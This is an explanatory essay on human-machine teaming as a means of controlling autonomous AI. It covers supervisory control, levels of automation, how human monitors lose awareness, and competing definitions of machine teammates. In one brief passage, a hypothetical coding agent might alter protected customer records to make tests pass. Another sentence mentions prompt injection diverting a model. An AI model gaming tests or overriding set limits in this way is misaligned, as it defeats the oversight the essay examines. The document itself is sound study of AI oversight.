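# Human–machine teaming as a way to control autonomous AI: what makes a machine a teammate, who assigns the tasks, and whether foundation models qualify

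## From supervising machines to working with them

Human–machine teaming is the idea that people and autonomous agents can work as a team toward a common goal, each in a distinct role. An autonomous agent here is a computer system that can make some decisions and act without step-by-step instruction. The idea, also called human–autonomy teaming or human–AI teaming, comes from human factors, the field that studies how people operate machines. Much of the research concerns aircraft, vehicles and military operations. Some authors now propose teaming as a way to control AI systems that nobody can supervise step by step. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue in *Human control of AI systems* that control should come from people and AI systems acting together rather than from human supervision alone.

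Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can read, write and run software, to fix a fault in a payment program. The agent searches the code, rewrites three files, runs the tests, sees one fail and tries another approach. The programmer reads a summary at the end and accepts the changes. A compiler also transforms her work without asking her anything, and nobody would call it a colleague, but it follows fixed rules, while the agent chose which files to change. If the program later charges a customer twice, it is hard to say how much control the programmer had. She set the goal and could have refused the result, but she never saw most of the decisions that produced it.

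Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with a drone that replaces a trusted wingman, the pilot who flies alongside to protect another. The pilot's life depends on both machines. He sets a heading on the autopilot much as he would pick a floor in a lift, but he would probably be very uneasy about the drone, because he would have to believe that it will help him when something unexpected happens. They take this to be a difference in kind between using a tool and relying on a teammate. The pilot is hypothetical, so the comparison illustrates their view but does not test it.

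### What a team is

Researchers have studied human teams in the field since the 1950s, including military units, submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions. The usual starting point is still a definition that Salas and colleagues published in 1992, in which a team has two or more members who work interdependently and adaptively toward a common goal, each with a specific role and a limited period of membership. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies expert committee's report concerned mainly with military operations, adopts this definition.

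The main requirement in this definition is interdependence, which means that each member's work or outcome depends on what the others do. The National Academies committee gives two examples that lack it. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are tools whose capabilities don't depend on the soldier's. Several people who report separately to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team either, because even if they share a goal, none of them needs anything from the others.

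Because team members depend on one another, a team's performance is not simply the sum of its members' individual performances. Researchers therefore separate taskwork, the skills a job requires, from teamwork, the skills of fitting one person's work to another's. For example, landing a helicopter is taskwork, while warning the ground crew that it will arrive late is teamwork. Lyons and colleagues report from research on human groups that good teams tend to pass on information before anybody asks for it. They can do so because their members understand the task, the equipment and each other's abilities in similar ways, which researchers call having shared mental models.

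The 1992 definition refers to people. Researchers who write about machine teammates keep the rest of the definition but allow a machine to fill one of the roles, which critics doubt a machine can do.

### From operating to supervising

Automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person did or could do, within the situations its designers planned for. Outside those situations it tends to fail, often unexpectedly, which engineers call brittleness. What counts as automation also changes over time, as Parasuraman and Riley pointed out in 1997. Few people now think of a lift as automation, although it does the job that lift attendants once did.

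Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces how the human role changed from 1940 to 1985 as machines took over more functions. The account begins with wartime equipment that had displays operators struggled to read and controls smaller operators could not reach. From the mid-1950s, engineers treated the pilot or driver as one element in a control system and described human steering with the same kinds of equations they used for machines. Computers then came between the person and the process, and people began to give instructions instead of steering.

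In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, represents this as two loops. In the lower loop, a computer repeatedly reads sensors and adjusts the machinery without waiting for the person. In the upper loop, the person gives the computer a goal, reads its feedback and gives it another goal. For example, an autopilot continuously corrects the aircraft's position, while the pilot occasionally enters a new heading.

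Sheridan later broke the supervisor's job into five roles, which Tsamados and colleagues set out in order of time:

1. Plan: decide, before the machine starts, what task to do and how to do it.
2. Teach: turn the plan into commands or a program for the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic work to check that it follows the plan, and detect failures.
4. Intervene: take over once the machine has reached its goal, or interrupt it in an emergency and give it a new one.
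5. Learn: use the experience to do better next time.

The 1984 paper lists six roles because it counts noticing that the machine has failed or finished as a separate role. This role matters because a supervisor who does not notice a failure has no reason to intervene.

Sheridan compares the human supervisor to a boss with human subordinates. The National Academies note that Roethlisberger and Dickson had already used the term "supervisory control" in 1934 for the way human workers in a production team divided their functions. So the vocabulary for controlling machines came partly from human teams, well before anyone proposed a machine as a teammate.

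### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for how much a supervisor leaves to the machine has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank published it in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised it in 2000. The table paraphrases the revised version, which Shneiderman (2020) reproduces and criticises in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
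| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
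| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Up to level 4, the computer can only offer options, and the person has to act on them. At levels 5 and 6, the computer can carry out its own choice, but the person can still stop it. From level 7 upward, the person learns of an action afterwards, if at all. Authors who draw a line between tools and possible teammates often put it at level 5.

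A single number can hide how a system's level of automation varies within a task. The coding agent works at about level 7 or 8 while it edits files and runs tests, but at level 5 when it asks the programmer to approve the finished changes. Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be high on the scale at one stage and low at another. For example, a medical scanner might find and measure a tumour automatically but leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor.

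Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. According to Tsamados and colleagues, he had meant them as a way of thinking about machines and human roles, not as a guide for designers. The scale does not specify which level suits which job or when to change levels during the work.

### What happens to people who only watch

Monitoring looks like the easy part of a supervisor's job. Decades of research suggest that it is not.

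A supervisor needs situation awareness to step in at the right moment. Endsley defined this in 1988 as perceiving what is going on in the surroundings, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An air traffic controller with this awareness sees two aircraft on the screen, understands that their paths cross and expects a conflict in four minutes. People who work with automated systems tend to lose some of this awareness. They are slower to detect a problem and then slower to understand it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

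Tsamados and colleagues describe how the problem makes itself worse. An operator who rarely does the task loses skill at it, becomes less sensitive to important signals and grows complacent. When a situation arises that the automation's designers did not foresee, the operator has to take over without knowing what state the system is in or where it went wrong. The organisation sees this as the operator's failure to intervene in time and may respond by automating more, which leaves the next operator with even less to do.

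Tsamados and colleagues point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where operators could not work out what had caused the failure or how to resolve it. A third case is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. An Army investigation found missing training standards, unclear procedures for autonomous operation and operators who commonly lost track of what was in the air. Such accidents have several causes, and even in the account of the Patriot that Tsamados and colleagues cite, poor understanding of human supervisors is only part of the explanation. The cases show how badly a late takeover can go, but not how often supervision fails, because nobody investigates the shifts on which it worked.

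Better machines leave the problem in place and may make it worse. Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial but the human less likely to have kept the necessary skills. Endsley restated the point in 2017, arguing that as automation becomes more reliable, the people who oversee it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. The programmer faces the same risk, because a hundred good changes from the coding agent give her reason to read the next one less carefully.

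### Foundation models and AI agents

Most of the machines in this literature did one job, or a few. A foundation model, such as a large language model, is trained on very broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Developers generally train these models by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Foundation models can take in and produce text, images, video and code, and people can instruct them in ordinary language. An AI agent, such as a coding agent, is a foundation model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out many steps toward a goal.

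The supervisor's five roles are hard to apply to systems built on foundation models. As Tsamados and colleagues observe, people steer these systems mainly through written prompts throughout the work, so teaching and intervening become hard to separate. Monitoring is also harder, because the same request can produce different results and the model sometimes makes up information. An attacker can also plant text that diverts the model from its instructions, which is called prompt injection. And since users can ask for almost anything, designers cannot list in advance the situations the system will meet, although the definition of automation assumes that they can.

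### Where the teaming idea came from

Researchers proposed treating machines as teammates long before foundation models existed. In the 1980s most researchers still saw intelligent programs as subordinate aids to a human user, though a few had begun to discuss computer "associates" that could work with a person or independently as the situation required. In 1991 Malin and colleagues, in a report for NASA, described a team made up of an intelligent system and its operator, who might be an astronaut on board or a flight controller on the ground. Other researchers asked what would make a machine a good "team player". In 1997 Rich and Sidner proposed that the principles behind human collaboration should also govern software agents that deal with people.

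A 1996 experiment by Nass and colleagues gave the idea some early support. People worked with a computer, and the experiment varied whether the two depended on each other. When they did, participants saw the computer as more like themselves, rated its information as better and friendlier, saw themselves as more cooperative, and changed their answers more often to match the computer's. These findings concern how people regard a computer and do not show that the pairs did better work. People who conform more readily to a machine will also adopt its mistakes more readily.

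The term "human–autonomy team" became common only after about 2015, when progress in machine learning gave researchers agents capable enough to use in experiments with people. Armed forces were interested, according to Lyons and colleagues, because they hoped to carry out missions with fewer soldiers and needed machines that could cope when planners could not specify everything beforehand. By 2017 NASA researchers had set out three requirements for such teams: two-way communication about goals and reasons, transparency about what the automation is doing and why, and an interface through which the operator directs how tasks move between person and machine. In 2022 the National Academies judged that AI systems still fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, though that judgment predates today's AI agents.

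Researchers now disagree about what a machine teammate is. Some define it by self-governance, so any agent above a certain level of autonomy may qualify. Others, including Shneiderman, hold that computers are tools however capable they become and that designers should stop calling them teammates. Still others care less about how autonomous a machine is than about how well it coordinates with the people around it.

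These views lead to different answers to three questions. When the work changes, should the person or the machine reassign the tasks? Do systems built on foundation models govern themselves in the sense the threshold requires? If people work with such systems as teammates, do the people stay in control of the outcome?

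## Definitions that make self-governance the mark of a teammate

Researchers know a good deal about how people work with automation, including how operators come to trust it too much and lose track of what it is doing. These findings apply to a software agent that chooses its own actions if it is just another form of automation, but if it is a different kind of machine, researchers who use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably are mixing results about the two. O'Neill, McNeese, Barron and Schelble raise this problem in a 2022 *Human Factors* review of the experimental research. They propose that a machine can count as a teammate only if it reaches level 5 or higher on the ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer can carry out its own suggestion once a person approves it.

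Other authors also treat self-governance as part of what separates a teammate from a tool, but they do not all mean the same thing by it and rarely give a usable cut-off.

### Why self-governance might matter

A pilot who knows exactly what the autopilot will do doesn't need to think about its intentions. One argument for drawing the line at self-governance is that when a machine's next action is not obvious, the person has to form a view of what it is trying to achieve and what it can do, much as people do with each other. Lyons and colleagues conclude that people need this social kind of cooperation when a machine is hard to predict and its work is closely tied to theirs.

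They cite an experiment in which a program proposed new routes for a drone. Participants complied twice as often when they could see the program's reasons for the change, and their trust in the program no longer predicted whether they complied. This fits the argument, since people who can see the reasons have less need for trust. But the experiment measured compliance, and people might comply just as readily with a bad plan that comes with a plausible reason.

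A teammate also has to be able to help before anybody asks. In good human teams, members cover for each other when somebody falls behind. A machine that only answers requests cannot do this. Lyons and colleagues therefore treat agency, which they define as the capability and authority to act, as necessary for any teammate.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that agency comes before the other qualities people look for in a teammate. They think no one could see a machine as benevolent, communicative or well coordinated without first seeing it as able to act for itself. They also cite experiments by Walliser and colleagues in which performance suffered when people regarded an agent as a tool instead of a teammate. If this result holds outside the laboratory, designers have a practical reason to find out what makes people see a machine as one or the other.

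### Five definitions compared

*An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) defines teammate-likeness as the extent to which a machine's operator perceives it as a teammate with agency, and as benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronised, rather than as a mere instrument. Because this depends on the operator's perception, the same machine can be something like a colleague to one person and a tool to another.

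Madni and Madni's *Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* (2018) defines human–machine teaming as "the dynamic arrangement of humans and cyber-physical elements into a team structure" that uses the strengths of each and works around their limitations. Cyber-physical elements are machines that combine software with sensors and moving parts. In what they call adaptive teaming, the team also reorganises itself as circumstances change, partly to keep the person's mental workload manageable.

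The table sets these two definitions beside the other three.

| Definition | What the machine must be like | What the task must be like | How roles are assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynne and Lyons | The operator perceives it as having agency, good intentions and rich communication | The operator perceives the work as interdependent | Not part of the definition |
| Madni and Madni | It has strengths that make up for human limitations; it may be only semi-autonomous | Shared goals that neither side could reach alone | Dynamically; in adaptive teaming, roles change with the context |
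| Lyons and colleagues | It has agency, communicates, makes its intent clear and shares mental models with the person | Interdependent | Members divide the work, with no rule about when the division changes |
| O'Neill and colleagues | It works at level 5 or above, and people see it as having agency | Interdependent in both activities and outcomes, with a common goal | Each member has a distinct, recognised role, which need not change |
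| Tsamados and colleagues | It has more autonomy than traditional automation | The result comes from collaboration among the members | Roles must change with the members' self-governance |

Every row includes some form of interdependence, but the requirements for the machine and for roles vary much more. Rix's systematic review of this literature, *From Tools to Teammates*, found the same inconsistency about what a machine teammate needs, and found that researchers often ignore work on human teams.

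Even in a familiar case, whether a program counts as a teammate can depend on the definition. Lyons and colleagues mention novice chess players who teamed with a computer program and outplayed masters, which they call a classic example of why such teams are worth having. If the program suggested moves and the players decided whether to make them, it worked at level 4 at most, and O'Neill and colleagues would class it as a tool.

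### How the level-5 threshold works

O'Neill and colleagues start from interdependence, both in what team members do and in what they get out of it. Their argument rests partly on the 1996 experiment by Nass and colleagues, in which people who depended on a computer came to see it as more like themselves. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Walliser and colleagues, in which people felt more positive and teams did better when the person's and the agent's outcomes depended on each other.

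They also require people to know who is on the team, a condition taken from Hackman, a leading researcher on human teams, who insisted that real teams have clear boundaries. Each agent must occupy a distinct role that a person would otherwise have to fill, and the people on the team must recognise the agent as a member. If they do not, the group is not a human–autonomy team under this definition, however capable the machine is.

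Interdependence is necessary but not sufficient for a machine to count as a teammate. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher uses a program that ranks the nearest vehicles. The two are interdependent because she relies on the ranking, which depends on her reports of which crews are busy. But the program only narrows the options, and she makes every decision. O'Neill and colleagues call this a human–automation team, because the machine lacks agency.

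They describe agency as independence, self-government and proactivity. To decide which machines have enough of it, they group the ten levels into bands. Level 1 is manual control, levels 2 to 4 have no autonomy and count as tools, levels 5 and 6 are partial autonomy, and levels 7 to 10 are high autonomy.

Wright and colleagues had already described both break points in 2018, as natural breaks below level 5 and above level 6. O'Neill and colleagues explain the lower break by saying that a computer at levels 2 to 4 has no discretion and does nothing useful for the team without a preprogrammed instruction, so people are unlikely to see it as having agency. The upper break marks a loss of human control. Parasuraman and Riley noted in 1997 that a computer at level 7 tells the operator what it has done, but the operator cannot control the result.

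O'Neill and colleagues' definition of a human–autonomy team requires interdependence, a common goal and a recognised, distinct role for each member. Self-governance enters it only through the term "autonomous agent", for which they set the level-5 condition separately. Their review also describes an autonomous agent as a computer entity "with a partial or high degree of self-governance" in decision-making, adaptation and communication, but this phrase summarises how earlier researchers had used the term. The phrase is often quoted, including by Tsamados and colleagues. Somebody who knew only the phrase might think self-governance was the sole requirement, but even a level-9 machine would not meet the definition if nobody on the team regarded it as a member.

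### What the threshold selected

O'Neill and colleagues needed a cut-off to decide which experiments to include. A study qualified if it was empirical, described its agent well enough to judge the agent's level of autonomy, and had at least one person and one agent at level 5 or above working interdependently toward a common goal. They left out physical robots because people may react to a robot's body as well as to its behaviour. Their first search returned 1,942 items, of which 476 contained the word "team" and 33 met the criteria. Further searches, mostly through the publications of prominent researchers, brought the total to 76.

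Of these, 31 studied partial autonomy, 26 studied high autonomy and 15 covered more than one level. The remaining four clearly exceeded level 4 but gave too little detail for the reviewers to classify them further. All 76 used simulations, 57 of them of military or emergency work. Field studies were eligible, but none met the criteria. In some experiments, a hidden person played the agent, a method called the Wizard of Oz technique. Such experiments can show how people treat a teammate they believe to be a machine, but not what a machine at that level of autonomy can do.

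RoboLeader, an agent in one of the two most common simulators, is an example of level 5. A person runs a reconnaissance mission with a convoy of unmanned vehicles. RoboLeader keeps the vehicles properly spaced, watches for events and suggests a change of route when something happens. If the person approves, it makes the change. O'Neill and colleagues count it as a teammate because it offers suggestions without waiting for a request and because its results and the person's depend on each other. Level 5 doesn't describe everything RoboLeader does, however, since it adjusts the spacing without asking, which by itself would belong at level 7 or above.

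The review cannot show that level 5 is the right place for the line, because it used that line to choose its studies. In the 15 experiments that varied the agent's autonomy, more autonomy generally went with better performance, lower workload and stronger trust. But 11 of the 15 raised autonomy by giving the agent more tasks, and an agent that takes over more of the work will usually lighten the person's load whether or not it governs itself. A few experiments also found that people thought best of agents with a moderate say in decisions, and all-human teams almost always outperformed mixed ones.

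*Is it me or is it us*, a pre-registered experiment, provided a more direct test. Each of its 94 participants dealt with agents at three levels of autonomy (none, partial and high). Compared with no autonomy, partial autonomy led people to see the work as more interdependent, the agent's role as more distinct and the agent as more of a team member, and to identify more strongly with the team. High autonomy had no detectable further effect. These results support a threshold between no autonomy and partial autonomy, at least in how people perceive an agent, but not the idea that a machine becomes more of a teammate the more it governs itself.

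### Roles that change during the work

Tsamados and colleagues think researchers use the word "teaming" too loosely, sometimes for any interaction between a person and a machine. They reserve it for arrangements in which the machine is more autonomous than traditional automation, the result comes from collaboration, and roles are "dynamic and adaptive to the self-governance of the agents". By this definition, an arrangement that fixes everyone's tasks in advance is not teaming.

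They do not explain how roles adapt to self-governance. A natural reading is that each member's tasks at a given moment depend on what that member can decide well and has the authority to decide. If the programmer and the coding agent had fixed roles, the agent would write every change and she would approve each one, however the work went. If their roles could change, the agent might find that it cannot tell which of two pricing rules is correct, leave that decision to her, and write tests in the meantime. Once she had chosen the rule, she might let the agent choose among the remaining fixes without her approval.

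Madni and Madni describe a military version, in which soldiers guard a parked transport aircraft with ground sensors, cameras, robot sentries and drones. The commander mostly monitors the machines but starts giving orders if they seem confused. A drone operator who normally gives high-level commands can take over the steering when a drone meets an unknown threat and requests help. In both cases, part of the machine's role shifts to the person. Neither their definition nor that of Tsamados and colleagues specifies who should decide on such a shift or what should prompt it.

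Requiring roles to change would exclude much of what O'Neill and colleagues count as teaming. In the most common simulator, used in 18 of the articles they reviewed, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer use a drone to take pictures of targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and the photographer work out a suitable altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good enough. A software agent can take one of the three roles. The three depend on one another and the agent has a clear job, so this is close to a model case for O'Neill and colleagues, even though the roles never change. Tsamados and colleagues use the same review to describe the state of the research, so some of their evidence may not concern teaming as they define it.

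The requirement is also stricter than what people usually require of each other. A surgeon and an anaesthetist work as a team without exchanging jobs. The 1992 definition by Salas and colleagues requires members to work adaptively, but they can adapt how they do their jobs without changing who does which. Tsamados and colleagues want more because they are looking for a way to keep control when something unforeseen upsets the original division of tasks. That is a good reason to design teams with flexible roles, but a weaker reason to say that people and machines with stable roles are not a team.

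### Four meanings of self-governance

The definitions disagree partly because "self-governance" can refer to at least four different abilities. The coding agent can illustrate each of them:

- **Latitude** is acting without a person's approval. The agent edits files without asking first.
- **Competence** is doing a task unaided. The agent can find the fault and fix it without help.
- **Goal choice** is deciding what to pursue. The agent would have to decide for itself that the payment program needed attention, instead of taking the job from the programmer.
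- **Self-restraint** is keeping to limits and commitments. If the programmer has told the agent to leave the customer records alone, it does so even when altering them would make the tests pass.

A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. Madni and Madni mention a smart thermostat that learns when people are home and turns off the heating by itself. It has latitude and, for this one task, competence, but it did not choose to save energy. A highly competent coding agent that has to ask before every edit has very little latitude. If its developers remove the approval step without checking its self-restraint, it gains latitude that it may not use safely.

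O'Neill and colleagues base their threshold on the machine's latitude to act. The ten levels grade how far the computer can act without approval and whether it reports what it did, but not how well it does the job. A program that makes poor decisions at level 7 therefore ranks above one that gives excellent advice at level 4. Wynne and Lyons also emphasise latitude, but they focus on the operator's impression that the machine has some freedom to decide.

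Madni and Madni call a machine autonomous if it can perform a task on its own. They treat autonomy as relative to particular tasks, since no system can do every task in every context. They also distinguish autonomy from intelligence, and they are most interested in machines that are intelligent but not fully autonomous. Their "semi-autonomous" system waits for human input before it acts, which puts it at level 5 or below. So although Madni and Madni use the same terms as the threshold view, some of the machines they most want as teammates may not meet O'Neill and colleagues' threshold.

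Lyons and colleagues include both the capability and the authority to act in their definition of agency. They also describe an agent as acting "when and how the agent desires", which hints that the agent may choose its own goals. But they limit this considerably. The organisation sets the overall objectives, the machine considers only nearer goals within them, and a human mostly leads the team.

Lyons and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from automation mainly by whether anybody had planned the action, while O'Neill and colleagues look mainly at whether a person has to approve it. Lyons and colleagues give the example of IMPACT, a US Air Force system in which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles by choosing from a set of "plays", as a sports coach might. The software turns each play into tasks for the vehicles and can reassign them as the situation changes. Lyons and colleagues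 call it automation if the software responds automatically to an event in a way that people agreed on beforehand, and autonomy if it responds to a new demand in a way that nobody knew in advance. Either response might happen without the operator's approval, so both could be at the same level on the ten-level scale.

Self-restraint receives the least attention, and it sometimes appears under other names. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which most people thought that autonomous weapons should be able to refuse orders that violate some rules of engagement. They treat this as support for agency, but a robot that refuses such an order is also restraining itself. Tsamados and colleagues make commitment a separate requirement for controlling AI systems through teaming. By commitment they mean that an agent binds itself to a course of action, so that its teammates can predict what it will do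 and notice departures from the plan, which may indicate a malfunction or an attack. On their account, an agent could be autonomous enough to join a team and still be bad at keeping commitments.

None of the five definitions requires the machine to choose the team's overall goal. A machine can meet all five while pursuing purposes that people have given it, although the word "self-governance" may suggest that it has purposes of its own.

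### How well the threshold holds up

The most obvious problem with setting the threshold at level 5 is that an agent at that level cannot act on its suggestion until somebody approves it. Wright and colleagues call level 5 a "supervisory control" level in the same passage that O'Neill and colleagues quote to justify the break point. A system can therefore count as a teammate while a person supervises it in the traditional way, which is the arrangement Tsamados and colleagues hope teaming will replace.

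The step from level 4 to level 5 is also small. At level 4, the coding agent might show the programmer a corrected file for her to copy into the program. At level 5, she clicks a button and the agent puts it there. The agent does the same analysis at both levels, and she can refuse at either. The agent gains more latitude at level 6, where it goes ahead if she says nothing. O'Neill and colleagues' better reason for including level 5 is that an agent such as RoboLeader shows initiative by making proposals before anyone asks. Initiative is a plausible mark of a teammate, but the scale does not measure it, since a program can also volunteer advice at level 4.

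O'Neill and colleagues concede that the difference between automation and autonomy is a matter of degree and changes over time, and that given current technology the distinction is "not entirely conclusive". They drew a specific line because their review needed one, and they invite later researchers to revise it. Level 5 works well enough for sorting experiments, since other people can apply it and check the results. There is much less evidence that it marks the point at which a tool becomes a teammate.

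Relying on perceived agency creates a different problem. In experiments in the 1990s, Nass and colleagues found that people can be polite to computers, apply gender stereotypes to them and adjust to their "personalities". Lyons and colleagues contrast Paro, a robot baby seal that prompts social responses although it has no autonomy, with a warehouse cart that plans its own work but has no apparent social relationship with anyone. Conversation may encourage the same reaction. *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as...* describes research that used simulated conversations to study what leads people to see AI as a teammate, on the premise that using ordinary language may make it seem more human. If that premise is right, a chatbot that only answers questions could seem like a teammate without gaining any latitude.

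One reply is that perception is only part of the test. A chatbot that people find charming would still fail O'Neill and colleagues' criteria if its autonomy never rose above level 4. Wynne and Lyons set out to explain how people perceive machines, which matters because people act on their perceptions. Even so, a definition that includes recognition makes team membership depend on the observer. Two programmers could use identical coding agents with identical permissions, and only the one who regarded the agent as a colleague would be on a team. That difference may help predict how each programmer behaves, but it doesn't change what the agent can do to the payment program.

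Evidence that agency drives these perceptions is also mixed. When researchers asked workers about technologies they considered intelligent, about a third saw the technology as a teammate, most prominently because of its agency and "humanness". In a later study, participants read stories about machines that were high or low on Wynne and Lyons's six factors. Lyons and colleagues report that commitment to the technology was uniquely related to interdependence, rich communication and a focus on the team; they do not list agency. People may mention agency when they explain what a teammate is but choose whether to work with one for other reasons.

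The top of the ten-level scale is also a problem, because a machine at level 10 decides everything and ignores the human, which a good teammate would not do. O'Neill and colleagues can exclude such a machine because it would not work interdependently with anyone, but then latitude is useful only as a minimum requirement. Researchers have also applied the scale to things other than latitude. In one experiment with the RoboLeader simulator, the agent counted as partially autonomous when it only kept the vehicles apart and as highly autonomous when it also gave advice about routes. The second version did more tasks, but a computer can give advice at level 4.

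Tsamados and colleagues do not use the scale. In a footnote they explain that they mean a higher degree of autonomy in a general sense, and that autonomy depends on context, can fluctuate and may not be measurable on one dimension. This is a fair answer to the objection that they reduce several abilities to one number, but it leaves them without a test that other researchers could apply. They state that systems built on foundation models have the autonomy that teaming requires, but whether this is true depends on which kind of self-governance they mean.

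## The view that AI should remain a tool

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, would not call a machine a teammate at level 5 or any other level. He has argued for decades that people should direct computers as tools. In 1997 he debated the subject with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative using information about their users' interests. Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and direct, and he recalls in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that their disagreement began with the question of control.

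The view that AI should remain a tool contains three claims: that machines cannot be teammates, that people should not call them teammates, and that designers should not build them to act like teammates. These claims need different evidence. The first is true if machines lack something that teamwork requires. The other two could be true even if the first is false, because an accurate name can still mislead people, and a machine that could be a teammate might be more useful as a tool.

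### Automation and control as separate scales

On the ten-level scale, the computer does more at each step and the person has less say. Shneiderman thinks the scale led designers to believe that more automation always means less human control. He proposes measuring automation and human control on separate scales instead.

A digital camera has high levels of both automation and human control. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but the photographer sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver no control, which is right because there is no time to ask the driver. A piano gives the player full control with no automation, since people play it partly for the satisfaction of doing it themselves.

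The same kind of product can fall anywhere on the two scales, depending on its design. Shneiderman's example is a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses that are too frequent | The patient squeezes a trigger, the machine works out a suitable dose from sensors and patient data, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices |
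| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals | The machine chooses the doses from sensor data, though it cannot sense how much pain the patient feels |

Shneiderman prefers designs that combine high automation with high human control. With a device that delivers pain medication, for example, the patient knows how much it hurts and the machine can estimate what dose is safe, so the machine can do more of the work while the patient keeps some control.

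He doesn't want people to have unlimited control. A jet's pilot, for example, can engage the thrust reversers only once a landing-gear sensor indicates that the plane is on the ground. The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem. Its designers believed that its automatic MCAS system could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and pilots received no training in how to override it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats these as two distinct risks, over-control and over-automation.

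Shneiderman recommends that designers combine high automation with high control by continuously showing users what the system is working on, letting it act in small steps that users can reverse, and reporting its progress and results. The coding agent in the payment example gives the programmer only a summary at the end. A version closer to his ideal would show each change as it happened and let her stop or undo it. But undoing a code change would not refund a customer whom the program had already charged twice, so she would also need to catch some mistakes before the code ran.

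There is no agreed way to measure either of the framework's scales, and Shneiderman lists objective measures as work still to do. For example, he mentions spell-checking as automation that designers have built carefully to preserve the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both automation and control.

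The camera shows that people can have more automation without losing control, if "automation" means how much work the machine does. If it means freedom to act without approval, more of it takes some decisions away from the person. Shneiderman often writes "automation/autonomy" as though the two were the same. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) goes further and labels the scale "AI autonomy", while still recommending that systems be high on both autonomy and human control. Its example of excessive autonomy is a trading algorithm that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react.

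A photographer can check the camera's decisions at a glance, but the programmer can check the coding agent's decisions only by reading the code, and if she reads all of it she loses much of the time the agent saved. Shneiderman's examples show that people can keep control of a highly automated system, but not how they can do so when the system makes many decisions that are slow to check. He also lists the loss of vigilance and skill among the remaining questions.

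### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher, helped start the research on machine teammates and later came to doubt it. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon reported an early experiment with 56 participants on people who depended on a computer. In 2007 Nass and his student Victoria Groom assessed robots against the requirements for a good teammate drawn from research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and will reject them as teammates.

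Without a shared mental model, a robot may fail to help when a human colleague would. Groom and Nass also thought that the word "teammate" raises expectations that robots cannot meet, and that people react badly when they find this out.

The usual reply is that some teammates are not human. In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) put the question to other human factors researchers on a professional forum and mentioned search-and-rescue dogs as an example. Nancy Cooke, who studies how teams think, answered that machines can be teammates just as animals can, and that researchers might do better to think of machines as another species. A search dog finds buried people by a scent the handler can't smell, and the handler decides where to search and what to do when the dog finds something. They depend on each other, although the dog presumably doesn't understand the rescue as the handler does.

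The dog is a good counterexample to the idea that every teammate needs a humanlike mind, but it does not show that any particular machine has the qualities that make the dog a teammate. A handler can learn over years how one dog behaves when it is tired or unsure. Stephen Gilbert, another participant in McCarthy's discussion, pointed out that people also form expectations of software assistants but may have to revise them after an update. If a programmer has learned when to doubt her coding agent, some of that knowledge could become outdated when the agent's developer replaces the underlying model.

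Shneiderman distinguishes people from machines for a different reason, because he believes computers are never legally or morally responsible for anything and expects this to remain true. But a search dog isn't responsible either, and its handler can still call it a teammate. His point is more convincing as a warning about how people might behave if they start to think a machine shares the blame.

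### Whether people should call it a teammate

The US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned autonomous/aerial vehicles" to "remotely piloted vehicles". Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on human-centred AI, approves of the change because it makes clear that the pilots are responsible, even when they work in Nevada and the aircraft is on another continent. He fears that calling a machine a "teammate" makes human responsibility less clear.

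Some support for this worry comes from a researcher on the other side, Christopher Miller, who argued in McCarthy's discussion that researchers should allow the idea of machine teammates because users already treat machines that way. He also said that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer but is more likely to blame a computer or robot when it does something harmful. This is only one person's observation, but it describes the shift in blame that Shneiderman wants to prevent. In the same discussion, Stephanie Tulk Jesso cited research in which giving a self-driving car a human name and voice could make people trust it more and think it more competent.

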